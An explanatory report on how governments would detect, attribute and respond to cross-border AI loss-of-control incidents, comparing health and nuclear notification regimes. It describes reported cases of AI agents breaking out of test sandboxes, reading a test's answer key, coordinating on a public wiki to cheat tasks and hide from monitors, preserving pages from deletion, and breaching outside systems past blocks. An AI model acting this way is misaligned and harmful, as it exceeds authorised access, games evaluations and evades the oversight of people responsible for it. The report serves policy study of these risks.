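# How states would attribute and respond to an AI loss-of-control incident abroad

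## What counts as a loss-of-control incident abroad

An AI loss-of-control incident occurs when an AI system acts outside the limits its operators set and they cannot promptly stop or correct it. AI systems do much of their work over the internet, so the people harmed may live in a different country from those who built or started the system. The government of the harmed country, the affected state, then has both a computer-security problem and a diplomatic one, and it may know very little about either.

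That government has four tasks. It must detect the event, which requires someone to notice the harm and suspect that an AI system is behind it. It must attribute the event by establishing which machine, model, operator and, if any, state is behind it, and how confident it is of each. It must interpret the event, because the same act can be a blunder or a hostile move. And it must respond, whether by blocking traffic, calling a foreign government or retaliating. In practice, these tasks overlap and happen out of order. A power company will disconnect an infected machine long before anyone has attributed the event, and ministers may have to speak in public while investigators are still reading logs.

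No AI loss-of-control incident has yet caused a crisis between states, so the best guide to how governments would behave in one is how they have handled similar cases. These include cyberattacks, disease outbreaks, nuclear accidents and stray missiles, though each is only partly comparable.

### Agents, and losing control of them

Most of the systems in question are AI agents. An AI agent is an AI model that is given tools and a goal and then takes many actions without a person approving each one. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) says that agents usually have two components. A large language model interprets the user's instruction and plans the steps, and a second component with access to the necessary resources carries them out. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a user tells a widely available AI to "generate money quickly", and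 the system, given no more specific instructions, breaks into hundreds of accounts at a bank.

Researchers differ on how far things must go before such an event counts as loss of control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND Europe study (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), defines it as a failure of human oversight, in which humans do not adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI and the consequences are unintended and potentially catastrophic. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, defines it as a system straying so far from its authorised constraints that the human operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the unwanted outcomes.

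*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses the narrowest of the three definitions, taken from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), under which nobody at all has control of the system, and recovering it would be enormously expensive if it could be done at all. That rules out an agent that has escaped the control of the company running it but that a cloud provider could switch off within the hour, which the IST definition arguably covers because the company can't stop it.

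Some definitions are looser. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) requires only that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. A bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in the US Senate in 2025 includes systems that operate beyond the scope their designers or operators intended, which would cover many ordinary software faults. In *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues reviewed definitions of this kind, found no consensus, and proposed three degrees instead: "deviation", which is fairly easy to contain; "bounded" loss of control, which does great damage and is hard but possible to contain; and "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and maximally severe, such as human extinction. They worry that without an agreed meaning people will raise false alarms over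 small events and miss the early signs of large ones.

For a foreign government, the low threshold in the opening sentence is more useful. Gruetzemacher reasonably uses a high threshold because he is planning for catastrophes and wants to keep lesser incidents out of the plan. But on the first day, nobody in the affected state can know whether control will be regained easily, with ruinous losses, or never, so a definition that depends on the outcome cannot help an official decide whether to start making calls.

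IST addresses the problem of degree with a scale that grades the state of the world by where seven warning signs appear. The signs include deception, manipulation and unauthorised acquisition of resources.

| Level | Name | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | No warning signs in research, testing or real use |
| 1 | Low | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same sign |
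| 3 | High | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern; two or more signs in the same system |
| 4 | Severe | Widespread incidents; three or more signs in a single case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
| 5 | Emergency | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, corrective measures ineffective, harm at scale |

The schema also has a threshold past which nobody can return the system to a safe state without destructive measures.

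The scale is hard to apply consistently. In August 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) placed that summer's incidents at Level 2, including the one in which OpenAI models broke into the AI company Hugging Face. It chose that level because the behaviour had moved from test environments into live systems and the cases converged on one sign, unauthorised acquisition of resources. But it also found three signs together in a single case from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, in which an agent invented online identities to press a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. The Level 4 row includes three signs in a single case, but the schema does not specify whether one item in that row is enough or several must hold at once. Two governments using the same table could therefore rate the same incident two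 levels apart.

Gruetzemacher sorts incidents by kind as well as severity. Where recovery is possible, he separates adversarial loss of control, in which an advanced AI system intentionally works to undermine human control, from accidental loss of control, which has systemic causes, such as many agents interacting faster than people can supervise them. An accidental incident stops once someone breaks the connection that sustains it, so he recommends circuit breakers, automatic cut-offs prepared in advance like the trading halts on a stock exchange. For an adversarial system, which adapts to whatever its opponents do, he recommends graduated measures that people authorise one at a time, from isolating a few machines to, in the extreme, shutting down power supplies.

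Gruetzemacher uses "adversarial" and "accidental" to describe the AI system, not the people or states around it, so the terms are easy to misread in diplomacy. A system that very persistently resists shutdown is adversarial in his sense, but the incident may still be an accident between two governments if neither wanted it. He also sets aside detection, verification and geopolitics, which is reasonable for a study of containment but leaves out most of what an affected state would have to do first.

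### Four readings of one intrusion

An affected state can interpret an event in four ways. The event is an accident if no person or state intended the harm. It is sabotage if someone caused the harm by deliberately tampering with another party's AI system. It is an attack if a state directed the system or knowingly released it against another state, and criminal misuse if a private person or group directed the system.

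Suppose an AI agent gets into a national grid operator's scheduling system. It guesses a weak password, copies a database, creates two accounts for itself and overwrites a file. Two cities lose power for three hours. The operator's records contain the commands, the times and the address of a rented server abroad.

The commands on the grid operator's machines could be identical in four different cases. The first is an accident in which a university group using that server asked the agent to improve a forecast of electricity prices, the public data ran out, and the agent overwrote the file as a side effect of getting better data. The second is sabotage. The group made the same request, but a third party had hidden instructions in a web page the agent was certain to read, and those instructions sent it to the grid. If the third party wanted the university's country to be blamed, this is also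 a false flag. In the third case, an intelligence service targeted the grid to see how quickly power would be restored. In the fourth, a gang targeted the grid and then demanded a ransom.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a paper on tracing agents to their owners, classifies harm by intent. Harm is intentional when it is the purpose of the deployment, and otherwise it is an unexpected consequence of a legitimate task. The test is clear enough, but the operator holds the evidence needed to apply it, in prompts, messages and payment records that the victim does not have.

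An incident can also be both an attack and an accident. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that loss of control can result from people deliberately releasing a highly autonomous system. For example, an intelligence service might send an AI agent to copy files quietly and find that it has also blacked out a city. The affected state would have to decide whether it was responding to the deliberate break-in or the accidental blackout.

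### Which country is "abroad"

An incident abroad can involve more than one foreign state. The developer state is where the model was made, the operator state is where the people running it are, and the hosting state is where the computers it acts from are located. If a Brazilian university ran a French company's model on servers in Singapore, the affected state would have three governments to contact.

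The hosting state can have the machines switched off, and the operator state can question the people who wrote the instructions. The developer state can ask the company that developed the model for any records of how the customer used it. The company has no such records for copies of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers.

If those governments refuse to help, the affected state would find it harder to contain the system. Containment, as Gruetzemacher describes it, targets what an AI system needs to run, such as data centres, networks and electricity, and in an incident abroad these are in another state's territory. He accepts that stopping a system that has spread across borders will require either coordinating with other countries or violating their sovereignty.

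### Kimi K3

A small case from August 2026 shows how quickly these roles can be split among different parties. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by AISI and its American counterpart, reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. The two institutes judged the model's hacking skills to be well below those of the newest leading models.

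Frontier Security, a US cybersecurity firm, then tested the model's defensive skills in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to cut a system off from the outside world. The firm built the sandbox with free software from AISI. According to The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026), a misconfiguration had left outgoing internet access open. Kimi K3 probed its surroundings and found that it could reach the code-sharing site GitHub. Without breaking into anything, it downloaded the answer key to the test and read off the solution.

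This was hardly a loss of control by most of the definitions above. The model went beyond what its testers intended, but nothing suggests that they were unable to stop it, so the incident meets half of the working definition and none of Gruetzemacher's. A lapse confined to a test would be Level 1 on the IST scale. The Senate bill's wording would probably cover it. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) offers a more suitable category. It sorts AI incidents into those that need international coordination, those that merit an alert to others, and those that need neither. A near miss that exposes a weakness in other systems or countries merits an alert. The scheme also escalates any loss of developer control immediately, even before harm appears. It is unclear how that rule applies to an open-weight model, since the developer gives up control of the copies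 when it publishes the files.

Headlines linked Kimi K3's sandbox escape to both China and Britain. The OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026), an entry in the organisation's public incident monitor with an AI-generated summary, placed the tests "in the UK". According to a Bloomberg report in Insurance Journal, however, Frontier ran the test independently and AISI had no part in it. AISI blamed the way Frontier had configured the tool. Frontier replied that it had used the default settings, as 衡宇 (2026) reported in *Kimi K3也失控了…学霸AI逃离沙箱只为找答案* for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Moonshot had no immediate comment, according to *Chinese Startup Moonshot’s AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say*, a Reuters story in Asharq Al-Awsat.

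The dispute over the settings matters because at least two parties usually contribute to an incident of this type, the maker of a persistent model and whoever left the environment open to the forbidden action, and they may be in different countries. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, audited 22 reports of AI agents exceeding their limits and found that in 20 of them the environment had allowed the forbidden action to succeed.

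The developer state was therefore China, and the operator state appears to have been the United States, where Frontier is based. Britain had supplied the tool, a role that none of the three categories covers. The hosting state is unknown because the Bloomberg and Reuters reports and The Next Web's article don't say where the computers were. There may have been two hosting states if Frontier used Moonshot's online service, because the model would have run on servers Moonshot chose while its commands took effect somewhere else. If Frontier ran a downloaded copy, the model and the sandbox could have been in the same place.

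Suppose the answer key had not been on a public site and Kimi K3 had gone through a hospital network in a fourth country to get it. An official there who relied on the headlines would have called Beijing or London. Beijing could have pressed Moonshot, which could have closed an account if Frontier was using the online service but could have done nothing about a downloaded copy. London could have explained the software. Frontier's staff could have ended the test, so the most useful call would have been to Washington, but the official would have had to know Frontier's name to think of calling there.

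## How a government would find out

In the Kimi K3 case, the testers made public that an AI system had gone further than they intended, so an official in another country would have known about it. Most affected states would begin with less evidence, perhaps a slow server or files that nobody remembers changing.

To detect a loss-of-control incident, someone has to notice that something is wrong and work out that an AI agent is causing it, rather than a person or an ordinary program. They also have to establish that nobody is steering the agent, meaning that no person wants it to do what it is doing. Attribution is a separate task, because a government can know that an unsteered agent is loose in a hospital network without knowing whose it is. It can also identify the owner and still be unsure whether the owner sent the agent.

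Each finding changes what a government should do. An administrator can block suspicious traffic without knowing what is sending it. If an agent is sending it, defenders should expect it to work through the night, and it may be one of many copies. If nobody is steering the agent, threatening its operator achieves little, because the operator did not choose the behaviour. Alerting the operator, however, may end the incident in minutes.

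### A message board in Graz

Between May and July 2026, OpenAI agents that had gone beyond their test environment used DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers, as a message board. They shared ways to cheat on their tasks and hide what they were doing. They made more than 15,000 edits, according to *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter, Reuters, September 4).

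Different people made the three findings, months apart. The programmer Simon Willison drew up a timeline from the researchers' report. The agents made their first test edits on a related wiki on May 11 and moved to DseWiki on May 24. On June 2 a human moderator noticed the pages and cleaned them up as spam. Somebody therefore knew within nine days that something was wrong, which is all a moderator needs to know to start deleting. The cleanup didn't help much, and from June 16 the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. Cornelißen (2026) reported in *Wie OpenAIs Agenten ein Grazer Wiki übernahmen* that on the busiest days the moderator managed about 100 deletions while the agents added about 400 pages. The posts ended on July 2.

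As far as anyone has reported, nobody outside OpenAI recognised that AI agents had written the pages until late August. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, an AI researcher, found the pages then while searching the web for unauthorised agent activity. The last post was nearly two months old. Seetharaman and Satter describe several signs that the writers were AI agents. They edited faster than any person could, worked on technical questions typical of the tests that AI companies set their models, and called one another agents. About half had names like "OpenAIResearcher". Anyone can choose such a name, and an ordinary script can also edit quickly, so neither proves much. The messages are better evidence because they included a warning to other agents that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, which an ordinary script would not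 produce.

It was harder to show that nobody was directing the agents. Von Arx argued that OpenAI was very unlikely to want its agents coordinating on the open internet, which is a sensible guess about the company's wishes, but still a guess. OpenAI settled the question after the story appeared, when it called the episode misalignment, the field's word for an AI system failing to follow human intentions.

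It is unclear how long OpenAI had known. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that officials there had learned of it weeks earlier. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the posts stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the site, and that the researchers took this to mean that staff had found the agents and shut them down. That would mean the company knew by early July. But Reuters describes OpenAI employees visiting *after* the episode, which would show only that staff eventually looked at the site.

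DseWiki is an Austrian site written in German, though most reports called it a German site. Cornelißen points out that it belongs to a collection of wikis run by Helmut Leitner in Graz, who confirmed to the Austrian broadcaster ORF that the site was his. Cornelißen also explains that the reported totals differ because the researchers' figure of about 18,000 posts covers six wikis, four of them on Leitner's installation, while Reuters counted only DseWiki. The researchers' published dataset contains 14,666 edits, 13,403 of them on DseWiki.

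The affected state was therefore Austria. An Austrian official who consulted the OECD's public incident monitor would have found two AI-generated entries. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) places the events in Germany from May 2023, and *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates them to spring 2024. Both entries are from September 4, the day of the Reuters story, so the monitor gave no early warning either.

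### What victims notice

Victims are well placed to notice harm because it happens on their machines, and they can notice it within hours if it is conspicuous. The wiki's moderator, for example, could see the unwanted pages. Quiet intrusions are harder to notice, even for a government.

On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got into non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a government health portal, according to the AI Incident Database. It continued past repeated blocks and wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI told the Australian government about this on September 10, twelve weeks later, Kanchwala (2026) reported in *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'*. OpenAI said the agent had reached aggregate data and file names but no patient records.

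The blocks suggest that the portal's defences had reacted to the agent. If so, nobody seems to have realised there was a breach, because Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it (Fortune, *'Expressed my disappointment'*, 2026). OpenAI says it notified officials after discovering the activity (Compton, *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website*, 2026), so some of the twelve weeks may have passed before OpenAI itself knew.

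On July 24, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, published advice on agentic AI prompted by the Hugging Face intrusion, which OpenAI had just announced. An OpenAI agent had been inside an Australian government portal five weeks earlier, but the government did not learn of this until seven weeks after the advice was published.

Operators with more staff and a reason to look can do better. On October 5 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that agents it linked to OpenAI had edited its wikis, attacked a shared note-taking tool and burdened its servers with millions of requests. Januschewsky (2026), in *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia*, stresses that the foundation discovered this itself and that OpenAI did not report it. The Graz story was a month old by then, and anyone running a large public wiki knew what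 to look for.

### What the developer can see

A company that runs its own model as an agent can make all three findings from its own records. It has the instructions its staff gave the agent and a transcript of every step the agent took. In principle it could see an incident as it happens, but only if a person or program is reading the transcript.

Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows that evidence of an incident can go unread. On July 30 the company announced that three of its Claude models had gone beyond their test environments and broken into the systems of three outside organisations. One of the organisations was a security company. *Anthropic Reveals Claude Escaped Testing, Breaching Three Companies* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Anthropic found the cases by reviewing 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. It did this only after OpenAI's disclosure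 about Hugging Face, and the earliest case dated from April. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* reports that Anthropic reached two of the organisations and that neither had noticed anything.

Anthropic's automated search of the 141,000 transcripts also missed a fourth intrusion, from January, which the company disclosed on September 9. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no more. That is reassuring, but how much depends on whether the second search was better than the first or only larger. Such incidents are hard to find because they are rare, and the original review found about one for every 47,000 runs.

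The January case also shows why a victim can rarely tell whether anyone is directing an intrusion. The record on the victim's machine would have shown an intruder using a stolen password to gain administrator rights, collecting more credentials, changing settings to make access easier and reading one person's private information. Any investigator would have suspected a criminal or a spy. Anthropic's transcript shows a model that had accidentally made its task impossible and had tried eight times to abandon it, but couldn't because of a fault in the test software. The model stated that it believed the victim was part of the exercise. The session ended when the model reached its text limit, and nobody at Anthropic knew about it for months.

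Developers may also find their own agents harder to monitor. Nolan reports that OpenAI's tests of its new Astra model found a substantial decline in how much the model's written reasoning reveals about possible misbehaviour. Somani and colleagues write that outsiders do little to validate developers' monitoring. That monitoring does not cover downloaded copies of open-weight models.

A developer that finds something may keep it to itself. Four people familiar with the matter told Seetharaman and Satter that some OpenAI investigators wanted to investigate this kind of activity more widely but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation.

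### What companies have to report

Somani and colleagues recommended in 2025 that governments consider mandatory reporting of AI risks and incidents. The three sets of rules that now matter most for the large American developers are the European Union's AI Act and its Code of Practice, California's SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. Companies can sign the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act.

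| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a company must report | Serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models: death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of fundamental-rights law, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; under the Code, also serious cybersecurity breaches | Loss of control that causes death or injury; theft of or tampering with a model's weights that does so; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Broadly the same incidents as in California |
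| Deadline | Act: "without undue delay". Code: 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour cases, an authority such as the police | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
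| Must the recipient tell a foreign government? | No, though the Commission may share confidential information with foreign regulators under a confidentiality agreement | No. The office may inform the governor, the legislature, state agencies and the federal government | No |

The 15-day and two-day limits come from the Code, although Nolan attributes them to Article 55 of the AI Act. A company that has not signed the Code therefore has no fixed deadline.

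The American triggers are narrow. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Nolan that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover events like the one on the wiki. The text of SB 53 supports him. Nobody was hurt on the wiki, in the Australian portal or in Anthropic's four cases. The clause on deception comes closest, since the agents on the wiki discussed how to hide from their monitors, but it applies only if the deception increases catastrophic risk. The law defines that as the risk of an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over a billion dollars of damage. A loss-of-control incident could black out part of a foreign city for an evening and still fall well short of that threshold.

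The European rules go further. On September 7, 2026, the Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when it arrived. Defacing a hobbyist's website does not seem to be serious harm to property, so OpenAI was either being cautious or reads the reporting duty more broadly than the wording suggests. Two members of the US Congress had asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face intrusion whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them said the company refused to answer.

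All three deadlines start only when the company learns that an incident has happened or that its model was involved, so they never start for a company that doesn't look. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs made a similar point about the wiki, telling Muncaster that "you can't disclose what you can't see." Even under a two-day limit, the report on Anthropic's January intrusion would have come months after it happened.

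For a government outside the European Union, the last row of the table matters most. Nothing in these rules would have led anyone to inform the Australian government. Austria was somewhat better placed because it belongs to the EU, which runs the AI Office, and because the Act provides for reports to national authorities in some cases. The rules also don't cover a developer with no business in any of these places, or an incident that begins with an open-weight model on a private machine.

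### Cloud providers, spies and volunteers

A cloud provider rents out the computers that an agent runs on or acts from. It knows who is paying and how much they are using, and it can watch traffic leave its network almost in real time, so some incidents should be easy to notice. Axios reported, for example, that one of Anthropic's models probed roughly 9,000 targets before it got into a company's system. But a provider generally does not read what its customers' programs send, and security companies probe thousands of machines every day with their clients' permission, so an incident could look like routine testing.

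In the Graz case, public server logs showed that much of the activity came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses. Microsoft probably had the customer's name in its billing records from the first day, but it had no obvious reason to look, because 15,000 wiki edits over six weeks is trivial traffic for a company of its size. In none of the published accounts of the wiki, the Australian portal or Anthropic's tests did a cloud provider raise the alarm. Providers can help more once a victim gives them an IP address and a time. Even then, the address may be misleading, and some of the agents on the wiki discussed using Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from.

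Intelligence services are the only source that doesn't depend on someone's willingness to speak. There is no public case of a service discovering a loss-of-control incident at a foreign laboratory, though a service that had done so would have good reason to keep it secret. In principle, a service could learn of an incident early. Reuters reported that people inside OpenAI knew about the wiki for weeks before the public did, and anyone reading their messages would have known too. A service might also learn whether the engineers believed they had lost control, which a victim cannot see. However, it would need a source in the right company beforehand, and there are many companies. A government that learned of an ally's accident by spying on the ally's industry would also find it hard to offer help, because the offer could reveal the spying.

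Governments can also examine models openly, by testing them before release. Britain's AISI does this, but only with the companies' consent. According to Muncaster, the Financial Times reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had withheld its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, from the institute. Even with access, such tests would show a government what a model can do, but not whether a copy had escaped.

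That leaves volunteers, who did surprisingly well in 2026. After the wiki story came out, people looked for other sites with similar activity. Fortune (2026) reported 12 more on September 9. A day later, Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) described a chat group called Swarmchasers that had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class. Cornelißen's *OpenAIs Agenten* (2026) put the total at more than 20. It also cited Reuters, which had looked at findings from six researchers and groups and judged that the behaviour was not hacking and was in some ways "closer to spam". The totals differ because each source counted differently and the search was still going on.

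The volunteers could read what the agents had posted but could not see who was running them, so most of the new sites in Axios' account were not linked to any company. Much of the account was not independently confirmed, and most finds consisted of a handful of posts.

Because these outsiders searched public pages, they could find only agents that wrote there, and could not have found the Australian intrusion or any of Anthropic's. Researchers whom a company invites in see more, but the company sets the terms. Nolan reports that OpenAI gave the three outsiders who examined the Hugging Face breach a few days on site and limited their review to roughly the week around the breach. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Nolan that such groups have to weigh how hard they press against the risk of losing access.

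### Warning signs that show from abroad

A government can watch for signs that an incident is becoming more likely. The IST scale in the previous section grades the world by such signs. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues took this approach from "indications and warning", the method intelligence services use to spot an approaching attack. In their framework, an *indicator* is a behaviour that would, in theory, signal a loss of control, and an *indication* is documented evidence that the behaviour has occurred. For example, moving field hospitals to the border is an indicator because an army planning an invasion might be expected to do it, and a photograph of the hospitals there is an indication.

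They list seven indicators for AI. The right-hand column below is a judgement about what another country's government could observe.

| Indicator | What the system does | What shows from abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtains access, permissions, data or human help beyond its authorised limits | A good deal, if the resources are in the affected state |
| Manipulation | Finds and exploits vulnerable people or situations, or works with other AI systems to get round human control | Something, if the target is local and reports it |
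| Self-preserving behaviour | Acts to avoid shutdown, correction or replacement | Occasionally, as when the agents in Graz made backup copies of pages a moderator was deleting |
| Deception | Systematically creates false beliefs in people | Single false statements, seldom the pattern |
| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually loses its alignment over successive deployments | Something, for released models that a government can test repeatedly |
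| Scheming | Covertly pursues its own goals while appearing aligned | Almost nothing without the developer's records |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursues a goal that worked in training but is wrong in a new situation | Only the result, because an outsider doesn't know what goal the developer intended |

Of the indicators of lost control, a foreign government can see unauthorised resource acquisition best, because it happens on other people's computers. But criminal gangs and intelligence services also acquire resources this way when they break into networks. Seeing it may tell the government that something is wrong and, if the intruder is fast and tireless enough, that an AI agent is at work. The government can hardly see scheming or goal misgeneralisation, the indicators that bear most directly on whether anybody is directing the agent.

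The list has another problem, both at home and abroad. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that all seven behaviours had already appeared in experiments, academic research or real use. Field hospitals at the border cause alarm because they are not normally there, but a new sighting of a behaviour that has already appeared elsewhere is weak evidence by itself. A government therefore has to work out whether sightings are becoming more frequent or more serious. That requires a reliable count, and the counts available in 2026 came from companies that had only just begun to search their own transcripts and from volunteers reading old wikis.

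## Whether the country where it began would tell the others

Other countries could avoid much of this searching if the country where an incident began told them about it. A notification duty is a rule that requires a state or company to report an event to others within a set time. The reporting laws in the previous section apply to companies, and none requires the authority that receives a report to warn a foreign government. No treaty yet requires one state to tell another about an AI incident.

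States have accepted duties to tell other countries about disease outbreaks and nuclear accidents. In both fields, the harm crosses borders and the country of origin usually knows first. Both also have a long enough record to show when governments comply, though that record is only an analogy for AI.

### The International Health Regulations

The World Health Organization's (WHO) International Health Regulations legally bind 197 states. The older version required states to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. In 2005, after the new respiratory disease SARS had spread from China, WHO's members rewrote the rules to cover any event that could spread disease internationally. The current wording is in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024).

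Each state names an office, its National IHR Focal Point, that WHO can reach at any hour. When doctors or laboratories report something worrying, national officials assess it with a flow chart in Annex 2 of the Regulations. A single case of smallpox, SARS, polio from a wild virus or a new subtype of human influenza goes straight to WHO. Officials must put cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, Ebola and some other diseases through the flow chart, along with any other event of potential international concern, even if nobody knows the cause. The chart has four questions:

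1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

A state must notify WHO if it answers yes to at least two of the questions. For example, it would have to report ten cases of severe pneumonia in a city with a large airport, even if nobody had died and no laboratory had identified a germ, because the outbreak is unusual and could easily spread abroad. The fourth question is strange because it treats the likely punishment for reporting as a reason to report. Even enquiries from foreign officials or journalists count towards a yes on that question.

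The state has 24 hours to notify WHO, counted from when it has assessed the event. Russia, Malaysia, India, the United States and New Zealand proposed a 48-hour limit on the assessment, according to a compilation by WHO (2023), but the adopted article has no such limit. An annex on national capacities says only that a state should be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours. Governments can also add their own steps. Under the UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*, once a case of a listed disease is confirmed, officials get sign-off from the health ministry and notify WHO within 24 hours of the confirmation. They may talk to WHO earlier if they strongly suspect a case.

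WHO may use reports from newspapers, doctors or other governments without waiting for the state concerned to notify it. It must first ask that state to verify the reports, and the state has 24 hours to reply with whatever information it has. If the state turns down WHO's offer of help and the risk is large enough, WHO should tell other states what it knows. A country that finds an imported case should also inform WHO within 24 hours where practicable, so an affected state can alert WHO to an outbreak in another country.

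In the last step, WHO's Director-General decides whether to declare the event a "public health emergency of international concern", after consulting the state and a committee of experts. The state cannot veto the declaration, and if the two still disagree after 48 hours, the procedure continues without the state's consent.

Amendments in force since September 19, 2025 added a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", and require each state to name an authority that coordinates how it carries out the rules. A state with too little information to complete the flow chart "should" now keep WHO advised, where previously it "may" have done so. Likewise, WHO "should" now share information about a state that has declined its help, where previously it "may" have done so. Annex 2 now specifically mentions clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown cause, which is how COVID-19 first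 appeared. Eleven states rejected the amendments, including the United States and Germany.

Nobody can fine a state for ignoring these rules, and many states answer WHO's requests late. Ramakrishnan (2026) reports in *WHA79 Documents reveal fragmented nature of the WHO’s Work in Health Emergencies* that WHO sent 255 verification requests in 2025 and that states answered 61% of them within 24 hours. But when PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas, sent a test email in December 2024, 32 of 35 states answered within 24 hours, 24 of them within the first hour. The two figures cover different regions and years, but they suggest that officials usually get WHO's requests promptly and that much of the delay comes from deciding what to say.

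States also leave many events unreported. In 2025 PAHO detected 157 public health events in the Americas, of which national focal points officially reported 78. WHO's surveillance of news and other sources therefore accounted for about as many events as official notification did.

### The nuclear convention

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident is much shorter. States adopted it on September 26, 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, and it took effect a month later. It has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's page *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

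The Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) applies to an accident at a reactor, a fuel or waste facility, or one of several other listed activities, from which radioactive material escapes or is likely to escape. The material must also have crossed a border, or be capable of crossing one, in a way that could matter for another state's safety. A state must also report accidents involving private operators, since the convention covers anyone under the state's jurisdiction or control.

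The state must then notify the countries at risk and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) "forthwith", a word with no number of hours attached. The first notice needs only the nature of the accident, the time and, where appropriate, the exact place. Further details must follow promptly:

- the facility involved and the "assumed or established cause"
- the type and amount of radioactive material, and how the release will probably develop
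- the weather and the results of monitoring
- the protective measures that the state has taken or plans outside the site

A state can warn its neighbours on the first night, before it knows the cause, because it shares only the data it has at the time and adds more later.

The Convention leaves the state of origin to judge whether a release could matter abroad. Under it, the IAEA passes on notices but, unlike WHO, has no power to act on unofficial reports or demand verification. The duty to notify does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, but states may report them voluntarily, and the five recognised nuclear-weapon states have said they would.

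In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied that its nuclear plant there was responsible, and no state has ever notified the others of an accident that caused the release. Since the levels in the rest of Europe were too low to hurt anyone, Russia could also have argued that the duty to notify never applied.

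### Chernobyl, as Sweden found it

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on Saturday, April 26, 1986, and Moscow told no foreign government. The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986) reports that on Monday morning, radiation monitors at the gate of Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant sounded as workers who had crossed open ground were leaving. The plant's managers found nothing abnormal inside the reactor buildings, but they declared an alert and evacuated everyone they could spare. Then a research centre about 200 km down the coast also reported high readings, and Finland and Denmark confirmed the same.

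The national defence research institute heard about Forsmark at 12:15. It ran a network of air-sampling stations built to check whether countries were obeying nuclear test bans. It immediately analysed the latest filter from Stockholm, and the proportions of radioactive substances on it showed that they came from a reactor accident. Weather data showed that the air had come from the western Soviet Union. By about 1 p.m., three hours after the radiation authority heard of the alarm, Swedish experts had ruled out all of Sweden's reactors and had a list of five possible Soviet sites, including Chernobyl.

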